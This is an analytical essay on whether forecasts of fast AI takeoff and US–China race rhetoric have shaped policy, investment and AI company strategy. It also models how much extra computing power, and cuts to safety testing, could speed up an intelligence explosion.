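Companies often attached China to otherwise unrelated requests. In its comments on what became the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on the data used to train AI. In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funded, ran advertisements about the race while opposing state AI laws. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu it was an "open secret" in Washington that adding the word China to a proposal would get it done.

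Liu also found that different groups had access to government under Trump and Biden. Trump's main AI appointees had ties to investors and companies such as Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and Peter Thiel's network. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior appointee, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Under Biden, the people with influence came more from Schmidt's circle, Anthropic and organisations supported by Open Philanthropy. Liu discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

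The Biden administration used the idea of an AI race to justify keeping chips from China, as Anthropic wanted, while the Trump administration used it to justify selling China some of them, as Nvidia wanted. If belief in a race had determined policy by itself, the change of president should have mattered less. This suggests that the race gave officials a reason their audience would accept, but that interests and personal connections had more influence on which policies they used it to justify.

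The study can't show what would have happened without the lobbying. Officials may appoint people who already agree with them, and companies often ask for things that governments were going to do anyway. Rendall and colleagues point to past cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from rivalry exaggerated foreign threats. Those cases make the pattern more believable, but they don't show how much difference the lobbying made here.

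Researchers could measure part of a forecast's influence on officials by randomly assigning them to read either a short description of a new AI system or the same description with a forecast that China will reach AGI in two years. Any difference between the groups in support for safety tests or a crash programme would come from the forecast. A third group could read a version that mentions China but not AGI, to separate the effect of ordinary rivalry from that of fear of a takeoff. No such experiment on officials has come to light, so the case that forecasts influence policy still depends on documents, timing and what officials choose to tell reporters.

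### How a race between two states could grow

Even a small effect on American policy could matter if China responds in kind. The two countries would then face the same security dilemma as Merton's two nations, with chips and data centres in place of weapons. Chip controls that American officials see as protection may look to Chinese officials like an attempt to keep their country weak.

A simple model shows how much depends on China's response. Let each country's effort be a number. Suppose the United States adds half a unit of effort for every unit it believes China is making, and China adds r units for every American unit. A forecast now leads Americans to overestimate Chinese effort by 20 units, so they add 10 of their own. China responds, the Americans respond to that, and so on. When both have finished adjusting, the total increases satisfy

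increase in US effort = 10 + 0.5 × (increase in Chinese effort)

increase in Chinese effort = r × (increase in US effort).

Solving these gives an American increase of 10/(1 − 0.5r).

| China's response, r | Increase in US effort | Change in Chinese effort |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 8.3 | −3.3 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 16.7 | 13.3 |

If China does not respond, the false belief still produces 10 units of extra American effort, but there is no spiral. At r = 0.8, the American increase is two-thirds larger and China makes 13.3 units of extra effort, so the Americans' belief has become partly true. r could be negative if American policy reduces China's ability to develop AI more than it increases its motivation. Chip controls could raise or lower r, because they make AI more expensive for Chinese companies but also give Beijing a reason to spend more on it.

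### What China has done

Most public evidence suggests that China badly wants AI, but not that it is rushing towards AGI. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its aim is to spread AI through the economy, partly because the population is ageing. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government does mention general AI, but only to say that the country will explore its "development paths". The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which transformed economies over decades without making one country all-powerful.

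The Chinese government's use of computing power is better evidence of its aims than what it says, because even a secret effort to build AGI would need chips. Transformer reports no concerted move to pool the country's computing resources, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. Rendall and colleagues note that neither country has adopted the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. They say only that China does not seem to be racing "in public", since a well-hidden programme would look much the same from outside.

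The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, a more ambitious goal than those in the Chinese government's plans. But they have much less money for it than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing combined, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, partly because they lack chips and partly because Beijing prefers it.

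They also disagree about what AGI is. Several prominent Chinese scientists believe it would need a body that can act in the physical world. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that building ever larger language models will lead to AGI. An American who hears that a Chinese institute is working on general AI may therefore wrongly assume that it is building larger language models.

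China has responded strongly to American pressure, mainly by trying to depend less on American technology. In March 2023, five months after the chip controls, its State Council declared that global competition and outside "containment" required China to become self-reliant in science and technology sooner. USCC quotes this statement as part of a longer history of Beijing seeking independence in key technologies, which goes back to at least the mid-2000s, so the controls probably strengthened an existing policy.

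*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* describes Chinese companies responding to the controls by turning to chips that the rules still allowed, better software, and models that need less computing power. Phenomenal World argues that the controls were at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have contained it. If so, r in the model may be above zero even though Chinese companies have fewer good chips. But more efficient models are useful to any company that pays for computing, so making them does not mean a company has joined a race to superintelligence.

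Some Chinese measures look more like securitisation. Amadori and colleagues cite the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment and a Reuters report that the government had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Governments take such steps to protect a valuable industry as well as to win a race. Discouraging travel still makes cooperation harder, because experts who do not travel cannot easily build trust with their American counterparts.

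### Whether China could be provoked

As late as October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought that only the US government was promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and that it might provoke China into a race the United States could lose.

Their judgement that China was not yet racing agrees with the plans and budgets described above, although their sources on China's conduct date from April 2025 to April 2026 and might miss a more recent change. There is less direct evidence for their prediction that China could be provoked. China's push for self-reliance shows that it reacts to what the United States does, but not that it would react to talk of superintelligence by trying to build it.

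Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told her that the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If that reaction is typical, American talk of a race may weaken restraint in China well before it leads to a Chinese crash programme. But this is a single comment, and an advocate of guardrails has reason to blame outside pressure for a lack of progress.

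Some evidence also supports the view that the race is already real. In October 2018, Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. The commission argued that he had intensified a long tradition of state technology programmes, including the one that produced China's atomic bomb in 1964. Rendall and colleagues themselves acknowledge an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers, limited only by money and physical constraints.

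Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a race. Xi's order shows that China wants to lead in AI, which few people dispute. Ferguson's description fits two countries competing for military and economic advantage, whether or not either expects an intelligence explosion. Only Helberg's claim that China is racing towards AGI directly contradicts Rendall and colleagues. The commission he sat on did not support that claim in its main findings about China's AI.

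A contest over chips and weapons could still turn into the narrower race for the most powerful AI. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which harsher American controls push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Paul Triolo gave a similar warning in the Cairo Review. A crisis over Taiwan could convince both governments that they need the most powerful AI as soon as possible, even if neither had believed forecasts of fast takeoff. Such a crisis could also delay takeoff, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

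## What the forecasts changed in investment and AI companies

Private companies spend far more on AI than governments do, so a forecast that changed their plans could speed up a race even if no official believed it. The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI for 2024, according to Transformer. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $250 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects, based on figures in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Belief in a coming takeoff clearly influenced some founders of the leading AI companies. Its influence on the present spending boom is harder to detect, because these companies also spend to serve paying customers and compete with rivals.

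### A fund built on the forecast

In late 2024 Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund based on his essay and also called Situational Awareness. Its thesis was that AI would need enormous quantities of chips, electricity and data centres. According to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*, a German article about the fund, it began with about $225 million. His partner was Carl Shulman, who had worked with Armstrong on the racing model. The fund gained 193% in 2025 and another 439% in the first half of 2026. By early July it controlled about $45 billion, including borrowed money and stakes in private companies.

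The fund held about four dollars of shares for every dollar of its own capital, so a 25% fall in those shares would have wiped out that capital. When AI stocks dropped in July, its banks demanded more collateral, and the fund had to sell most of its public shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. Its assets shrank to about $10 billion, mostly private investments, according to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*.

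Aschenbrenner did not give up the forecast. Dina (2026) reported in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* that his 24 November letter to investors predicted superintelligence in 2028 and disclosed a 65% loss for the third quarter. The fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September. He conceded in the letter that being too early is the same as being wrong, which applies more to an investor with loans to repay than to an essayist.

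At the end of September the fund held about $533 million of shares in five listed companies, mostly in SharonAI, an Australian firm that rents out computing power. The fund also held options on about $1 billion of other shares and funds, including the memory maker SanDisk and the power company Bloom Energy. Its largest holding in a private company was Anthropic, which went public in November.

Even if all $10 billion had gone into data centres, it would have been about 1.4% of what the four big companies planned to spend in 2026. Much of it could not have, because when a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the previous owner. The company gains only if a higher share price lets it raise new money more cheaply. Anthropic did raise new money in its public offering, which included 801 million new shares, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At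 the final price of $83, those shares would bring in about $66.5 billion before costs, more than six times the fund's remaining assets.

Someone who believes in fast takeoff may also take money out of AI suppliers. In his letter, Aschenbrenner favoured Anthropic and robotics but expected Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to lose value. His fund also came too late to have started the boom, and its initial $225 million was less than a thousandth of what the four companies spent in 2024.

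### Sales pitches and targets

AI companies can use forecasts to raise money. Altman made an early attempt in 2017, when he warned about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". Futurism's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, which summarises a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that he repeated the claim to American intelligence officials and answered "I've heard things" when they asked for his source. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of the Chinese programme.

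The same investigation described a "countries plan" from that year, in which Greg Brockman, Altman's deputy, considered playing world powers off against one another, perhaps through a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, called it a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous. OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit. OpenAI says nobody took such a plan seriously, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, but the *New Yorker* says documents from the time show that executives liked it.

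If the *New Yorker* is right, OpenAI considered creating a race between governments to finance itself. But the pitch did not convince the official who investigated it, and OpenAI later raised billions from Microsoft and other private investors. Anthropic addresses investors more cautiously in its recent prospectus. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that the company warns its use of AI in its own research may improve its models faster than it can develop safeguards. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but an investor who wants to own shares in the company that starts an intelligence explosion could read the warning as a reason to buy.

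A target differs from an ordinary forecast because the company that announces it can also work to meet it. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If its staff believe the date, they may drop projects that would produce results later, and suppliers may prepare the chips and power that OpenAI expects to need by then.

Moore's law shows how agreeing on dates can help an industry meet them. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. From the 1990s, the chip industry published roadmaps of what each generation of chips would require and when. Makers of lenses or chemicals could then start work years before chipmakers placed orders, and any firm that fell behind schedule risked losing its customers.

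Suppose a new chip needs three suppliers to be ready in the same year, and each independently has an 80% chance. The chance that all three are ready is 51%. If a shared date raises each supplier's chance to 95%, the combined chance rises to 86%, even though the technology is no easier than before.

OpenAI's target probably coordinates suppliers less than the chip roadmaps did. The roadmaps gave suppliers detailed technical requirements, while a power company can learn very little about what to build from the phrase "automated AI researcher". Contracts coordinate suppliers more than the target does. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. A supplier with a signed contract needs to believe that Anthropic can pay, whatever the supplier thinks about AGI. A target also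 can't guarantee the result. The whole chip industry knew Moore's timetable, but chipmakers fell behind it in the 2010s, when shrinking transistors became harder.

### Warnings that created competitors

Forecasts of dangerous AI had their best-documented effect on companies long before Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo published theirs. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Legg and Hassabis reached their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, as Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* (2021). Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn at length that superintelligence could kill everyone, had helped start the conference.

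OpenAI began partly as a response to DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. Altman feared AI, but in May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing it, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. They launched OpenAI with others that December. The email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit, contains the argument for racing to build a technology that people fear but consider inevitable.

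The pattern repeated in 2021, when researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace of progress left to found Anthropic, according to Transformer. Anthropic later became OpenAI's main rival. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* describes OpenAI falling behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026, then recovering with new models and aggressive price cuts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for a slowdown, but his company's success has given OpenAI a reason to hurry.

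Altman credited the warnings in 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this because Yudkowsky is a fierce critic of OpenAI, but the history of DeepMind's funding and Altman's email to Musk support much of it.

Other people would probably have founded AI companies eventually, especially after 2012, when neural networks began to beat older image-recognition methods by a wide margin. But DeepMind already existed by then, when few investors took AGI seriously. The warnings therefore plausibly brought some of the work forward, and they helped determine how many companies compete. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team can make a disaster more likely.

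### Spending and customers

The obvious rival explanation for today's spending is that customers pay for AI. The four big companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025. By October 2026 they expected to spend $720 to $740 billion that year, Fitzgerald calculates, and he thinks a trillion dollars likely in 2027. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster, as the yearly figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and its later filing show:

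| | Capital spending by the four companies | Anthropic's revenue | Revenue per $100 of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | $0.39 billion | $0.15 |
| 2025 | over $400 billion | $4.6 billion | about $1.10 |
| January to September 2026 | over $515 billion | $33.2 billion | about $6.50 |

The last column shows that demand for one of the main products grew faster than the spending, but it does not measure the return on that spending, because Anthropic is only one of many companies that use these data centres. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, compared with about 950 a year earlier. Microsoft's finance chief said in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft nevertheless cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion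 because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, a delay that a more exciting forecast would not have shortened.

OpenAI's figures are less encouraging. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, but its operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion by the end of September, while an earlier report had put it at $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that this figure did not increase in the next two months and that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

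Present demand cannot explain all the spending. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover its $895 billion of commitments, before paying for anything else, so it must expect to grow a great deal. The big companies spent $250 billion in 2024, when Anthropic earned less than $400 million, so expectations came before most of the revenue. Those expectations may have been partly self-fulfilling, since Anthropic could not have served its new customers without the data centres. But they were expectations about sales, which people can hold without expecting an intelligence explosion.

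Demand for computing also depends partly on belief in AGI. Anthropic has committed to deals with Amazon and Google, and AI companies pay for computing partly with money from investors. If some of those investors expect superintelligence, that belief indirectly contributes to the orders Amazon receives from cloud customers.

### Whether spending followed the forecast dates

The four big companies raised their spending plans even after forecasters grew less confident, which suggests they weren't basing those plans on forecasts like *AI 2027*. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its date for automated coding by several years. In January 2026, the companies planned to spend at least $640 billion that year, over 50% more than in 2025. They had probably settled much of this before December, but in July they raised their plans again, to between $720 and $745 billion.

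By July, however, the AI Futures Project had brought Kokotajlo's median date forward again. Between April and July, an earlier date was followed by more spending, but the January plans are evidence that the forecast didn't cause the increase. That evidence isn't conclusive, because the AI Futures Project was only one forecaster and AI companies were still predicting rapid progress. A delay of a few years may also matter little to someone planning a data centre. Google, for example, expects its servers to be useful for six years and its data centres for between seven and 40.

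Amazon and Google said in October 2026 that they would spend much more in 2027, before the forecasters made their much larger revision in November. If the companies announce record budgets in January 2027, people will be tempted to make the same mistake and conclude that the new dates caused the increase.

### How share prices have reacted

Share prices can react within minutes, so they can show a forecast's effect more precisely than annual budgets can. Economists use event studies to separate the effect of a piece of news from the general movement of the market. Suppose a share usually moves 1.5% when the market moves 1%. If the market falls 2% on the day someone publishes an AI scenario, the share should fall about 3%. If it falls 7% instead, 4 percentage points are unexplained. But if the share's unexplained daily moves have a standard deviation of 3 points, one at least that large, in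 either direction, happens on nearly one day in five. Economists therefore average over many companies, but this works poorly for AI shares because the same news tends to move them together.

There is no known event study of *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027*. The clearest case of a scenario apparently moving share prices is a pessimistic one, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm Citrini Research published in February 2026. It is a fictional account of AI destroying white-collar jobs and the consumer spending that depends on them. Shares in several companies it portrayed as losers, including DoorDash and American Express, fell on the next trading day, though investors were also worried about tariffs. The sellers feared that AI would damage those businesses, but that fear did not necessarily lead anyone to invest more in AI.

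AI shares fell in October 2026. SharonAI and Nebius, which both rent out computing power, lost 58% and 35%. According to NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24*, investors had begun to fear a slowdown in AI development, partly because of comments by Amodei and Altman in September. If that fear lowered prices, a public call for restraint made it harder for these companies to raise money. But share prices rarely take weeks to react to a speech or essay, and investors were also worried about debt, rising interest rates and the returns on data centres.

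The effect of company results on share prices is easier to trace. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its value, or about $500 billion, in one day after its earnings and revenue fell short of expectations. Amazon fell about 7% after reporting its results, while Microsoft rose about 4% after beating expectations.

The rise in Anthropic's share price after Aschenbrenner's November letter is easy to misread. He had called the company "shockingly cheap", and its shares went from a low of $73.85 on 25 November, the day the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the letter, to a close of $91.88 two days later, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter*. But the shares had been trading for only a week and had already swung between $115 and $74, so the recovery may have had nothing to do with him.

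### Belief in AGI, in profit and in rivals

The stock analysts who follow Anthropic do not appear to share Aschenbrenner's forecast. They expect its revenue to be about $55 billion in 2026 and $130 billion in 2027. Steady growth consistent with those figures would bring its annualized revenue to about $160 billion by the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner's fund projects $420 billion in its cautious scenario and $1.2 trillion in its faster one. An investor can therefore expect Anthropic to grow extraordinarily fast while still expecting far less than Aschenbrenner does.

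The big companies also explain their spending in commercial terms. Fitzgerald counted executives' mentions of superintelligence in their October results presentations and found none at Amazon or Google. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and a cloud business that could bring in a trillion dollars a year within five to ten years. Executives choose arguments that suit their audience, so this is weak evidence of what they privately believe, but it is better evidence that they can raise and spend hundreds of billions of dollars without asking shareholders to believe in a takeoff.

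Fear of a competitor can justify spending that would otherwise lose money. Suppose Google could invest $50 billion in AI and expect $40 billion back, a loss of $10 billion. If a rival's AI would take $20 billion of profit from Google's search business unless Google invests, investing is still the better choice. Google faces a threat of this kind. Growth in its search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, and investors worry that AI is taking business from search. This is an ordinary commercial race, and it would continue even if everyone at Google thought AGI was 50 years away.

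Looking at how AI companies divide scarce computing power would make it easier to distinguish belief in near AGI from the other motives. A company that mainly wants revenue would sell it to waiting customers, while one that expects automated research to decide the race would keep much of it for its own researchers. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026 from the same period a year earlier, an overall increase that could reflect either choice.

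## How much extra effort speeds up the takeoff

At recent rates of progress, a company that doubles its computing power would reach the start of takeoff only about three months sooner. Racing can also shorten the takeoff itself, because more computing power speeds up research. Developers who race can also save time without extra computing power by cutting back on safety checks.

### An earlier start

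Suppose takeoff begins when AI reaches some threshold of ability, such as doing AI research without human help. Developers can approach the threshold by using more computing power for training or by finding better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability. Better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

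As an illustration, let training compute grow 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. A developer that permanently doubles its computing power then reaches the threshold sooner by

ln 2 / ln 15 = 0.26 years,

or about three months. The gain is small because the existing trend would double effective compute in three months anyway.

A race might instead make computing power grow faster. If the threshold is 1,000-fold away, a developer whose total growth is 15-fold a year reaches it in ln 1000 / ln 15 = 2.55 years. If racing raises the growth of training compute from 5-fold to 7-fold a year, total growth rises to 21-fold a year and the developer reaches the threshold in 2.27 years, a little over three months sooner. By then it is using more than twice as much computing power as it would have without the race.

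Both growth rates are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite 4- to 5-fold annual growth in training compute since 2010. The estimates they collect for growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold a year for the first stage of training in small models to 10-fold a year for the whole process of building a model.

| | Training compute, yearly growth | Algorithmic efficiency, yearly growth | Effective compute, yearly growth | Time gained by one doubling |
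|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest combination | 4-fold | 1.5-fold | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Aschenbrenner's figures | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| Worked example | 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 3.1 months |
| Fastest combination | 5-fold | 10-fold | 50-fold | 2.1 months |

Extra computing power therefore gains less time when AI is already progressing quickly. If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimates, the gain in the worked example would fall from 3.1 months to 1.6. If effective compute only doubled each year, one extra doubling would gain a full year. So a race would bring takeoff forward the most if takeoff were further away than the forecasters predicted.

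In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. But the AI systems that help Anthropic's researchers also need chips to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite a statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. Money can therefore still speed up research even when it does not pay for larger training runs.

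The acceleration may also be smaller than it looks. METR warned that its index measures tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that three of its four measures of ability are best described by separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and for other models. On those three measures, the trend for reasoning models is two to three times as steep, but the fourth shows no acceleration. Developers began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from a new idea and how much from spending.

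The simple multiplication may understate the importance of computing power, because some algorithms help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms are useless beyond the scale that a developer's computing power allows. If computing power is the limit, the takeoff date depends on it alone, and doubling it brings that date forward by ln 2 / ln 5 years, or about five months.

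Spending on staff has a weaker effect. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast at one point but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour in AI research, and research also needs computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. For the same reasons, a company that hired enough engineers to write code 1.6 times as fast would speed up its overall progress by much less.

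### A shorter takeoff

Once AI systems do the research, the length of takeoff depends on how much each improvement helps them find the next. Economists measure this by the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the returns to research are 1.2. When cumulative effort doubles, software becomes 2^1.2 = 2.3 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.3 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of cumulative effort requires twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in 13% less time. Each later doubling is another 13% quicker, so progress accelerates without any new hardware. This happens whenever the returns are above 1, while returns below 1 make progress slow down. If the returns are 0.7, for example, the workforce grows only 1.6-fold,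 and each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before.

Racing adds research effort but does not change the returns to it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a common model in which

speed of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

Here A is software efficiency, C is computing power and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower the more researchers get in one another's way. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if the exponent on A is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β. The returns to research in this model are λ/β, so this is the same condition as before. It does not depend on C, so a company with more chips follows the same path at a higher speed.

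If λ is one half, research speed rises with the square root of computing power. Doubling computing power then makes research 1.41 times as fast, so a 12-month takeoff takes about 8.5 months. The same takeoff would take six months if λ is 1 and just over ten if λ is a quarter. A race could also effectively raise λ if experiments are the main bottleneck. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If many AI researchers were waiting for chips to test their ideas, extra chips would shorten takeoff more than extra researchers would.

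Nobody knows whether the returns to research are above 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate them at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. The lowest and highest estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency would instead give returns of 0.4 and 2.1, so the evidence is consistent with both progress that slows down and an intelligence explosion.

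Returns above 1 are also not enough while people still do much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark scores, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to 9% for each of the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained after February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers exaggerated, but also that the percentage is rising.

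In a later poll, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If research productivity really doubled, that would pass the 15% threshold as long as the newer model scored no more than about five points higher. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, since employees put little effort into their answers and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the whole company. Racing could hasten the arrival of models that pass the threshold, but it would not lower the threshold.

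Spending can also produce fast progress that isn't self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a "reproduction number" for AI progress, like the one used for epidemics. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next when the number is above 1, but progress can still be rapid when it is below 1. A race could therefore cause a burst of progress that looks like an intelligence explosion but fades when budgets stop growing. Such a burst could still be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

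Extra effort helps less once each round of improvement is close to its minimum length. Ord calls this length the generation time, and doubts that developers can bring it close to zero. He discusses a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI designs faster chips for itself. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so chip speed becomes infinite after four years.

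If we also assume that no doubling can take less than three months, ten doublings take 63 months. A race that makes the research twice as fast but leaves the three-month minimum in place reduces this to 42 months. All 21 months saved come from the first three doublings, because later ones take three months with or without the race. Extra effort would therefore shorten the slow beginning of takeoff but not its fastest part.

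Research that AI does not speed up can also limit overall progress. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost only halves. Spending more on the cheap process would then achieve almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to do best on tasks whose results are easy to check, so a race might speed up coding and mathematics long before the messier skills that a decisive strategic advantage would probably require.

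Whether a race can speed up takeoff by building more factories depends on the kind of takeoff. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish an explosion driven by software alone, one in which AI also designs better chips, and a "full-stack" one in which AI also helps produce more chips. They think the kinds that include hardware might start more slowly but could still become very fast. A software explosion would use existing chips, so a race could shorten it only if more chips were made beforehand. In a full-stack explosion, factories built during the race would keep adding to the speed. But a full-stack explosion would also spread power across many countries and industries, which makes winning the race less valuable.

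### Less time for safety checks

Cutting safety checks speeds up takeoff without any technical progress. Suppose a 12-month takeoff consists of four generations of AI, each of which takes two months to develop and one month to test. If developers halve the testing time, takeoff lasts ten months. If they keep the full tests and double their computing power, the square-root rule cuts total development time from eight months to 5.7. Testing still takes four months, so takeoff lasts 9.7 months, rather than the 8.5 it would last if testing sped up too.

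The extra computing power also makes the tests look more burdensome, because their share of the takeoff time rises from a third to 41%. A company that has just paid for twice as many chips will spend more of the takeoff waiting for test results before it can put them to use, and a rival will make more progress in each month of waiting. Rendall and colleagues warn that racing to AGI risks a race to the bottom on both safety practices and their regulation.

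Recursive self-improvement puts more pressure on efforts to reduce risk even if no one skips a test. Ord expects it to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's efforts to understand what is happening. A month of testing may have to cover ten times as much new capability as before, so keeping the same schedule would mean checking less thoroughly.

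Skipping tests can also cause delays. If leaving out a month of tests adds a 20% chance of an accident that stops work for six months, the expected delay is 1.2 months, more than the month saved. Skipping the tests saves time on average only if the added chance of such an accident is below one in six. A company desperate to finish first may still take the risk, because a delay would be little worse for it than finishing second.

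### When money buys little extra computing power

More spending on AI speeds up takeoff only if it produces more working chips. An AI processor needs fast memory, electricity and a building to house it, and a shortage of any one can leave the others idle. If companies increase their spending by 50% but manufacturers can supply only 10% more computing power in time, prices rise by about 36%, and takeoff in the worked example starts less than two weeks sooner. If supply also rose by 50%, takeoff would start almost eight weeks sooner.

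High prices encourage manufacturers and power companies to expand, but a new data centre that opens in 2029 cannot speed up a takeoff that starts in 2027. A forecast published years before takeoff has more time to increase supply than one published months before, which is a reason to take the influence of *Situational Awareness* more seriously than that of the forecasts that followed METR's report in November 2026.

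Some shortages have political causes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Talk of a race with China could help developers overcome such opposition, but forecasts that AI will soon replace most workers could strengthen it.

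When chips are scarce, a race may also shift them between companies more than it increases production. If a government pooled the chips of three equal companies in one project, the project would have three times the computing power of each company and would reach the threshold almost five months sooner. But if a race leads investors to fund a second company that takes half of the first one's chips, both companies would reach the threshold about three months later than the first would have alone. A forecast that creates competitors could therefore delay takeoff unless the competition also attracts enough new supply.

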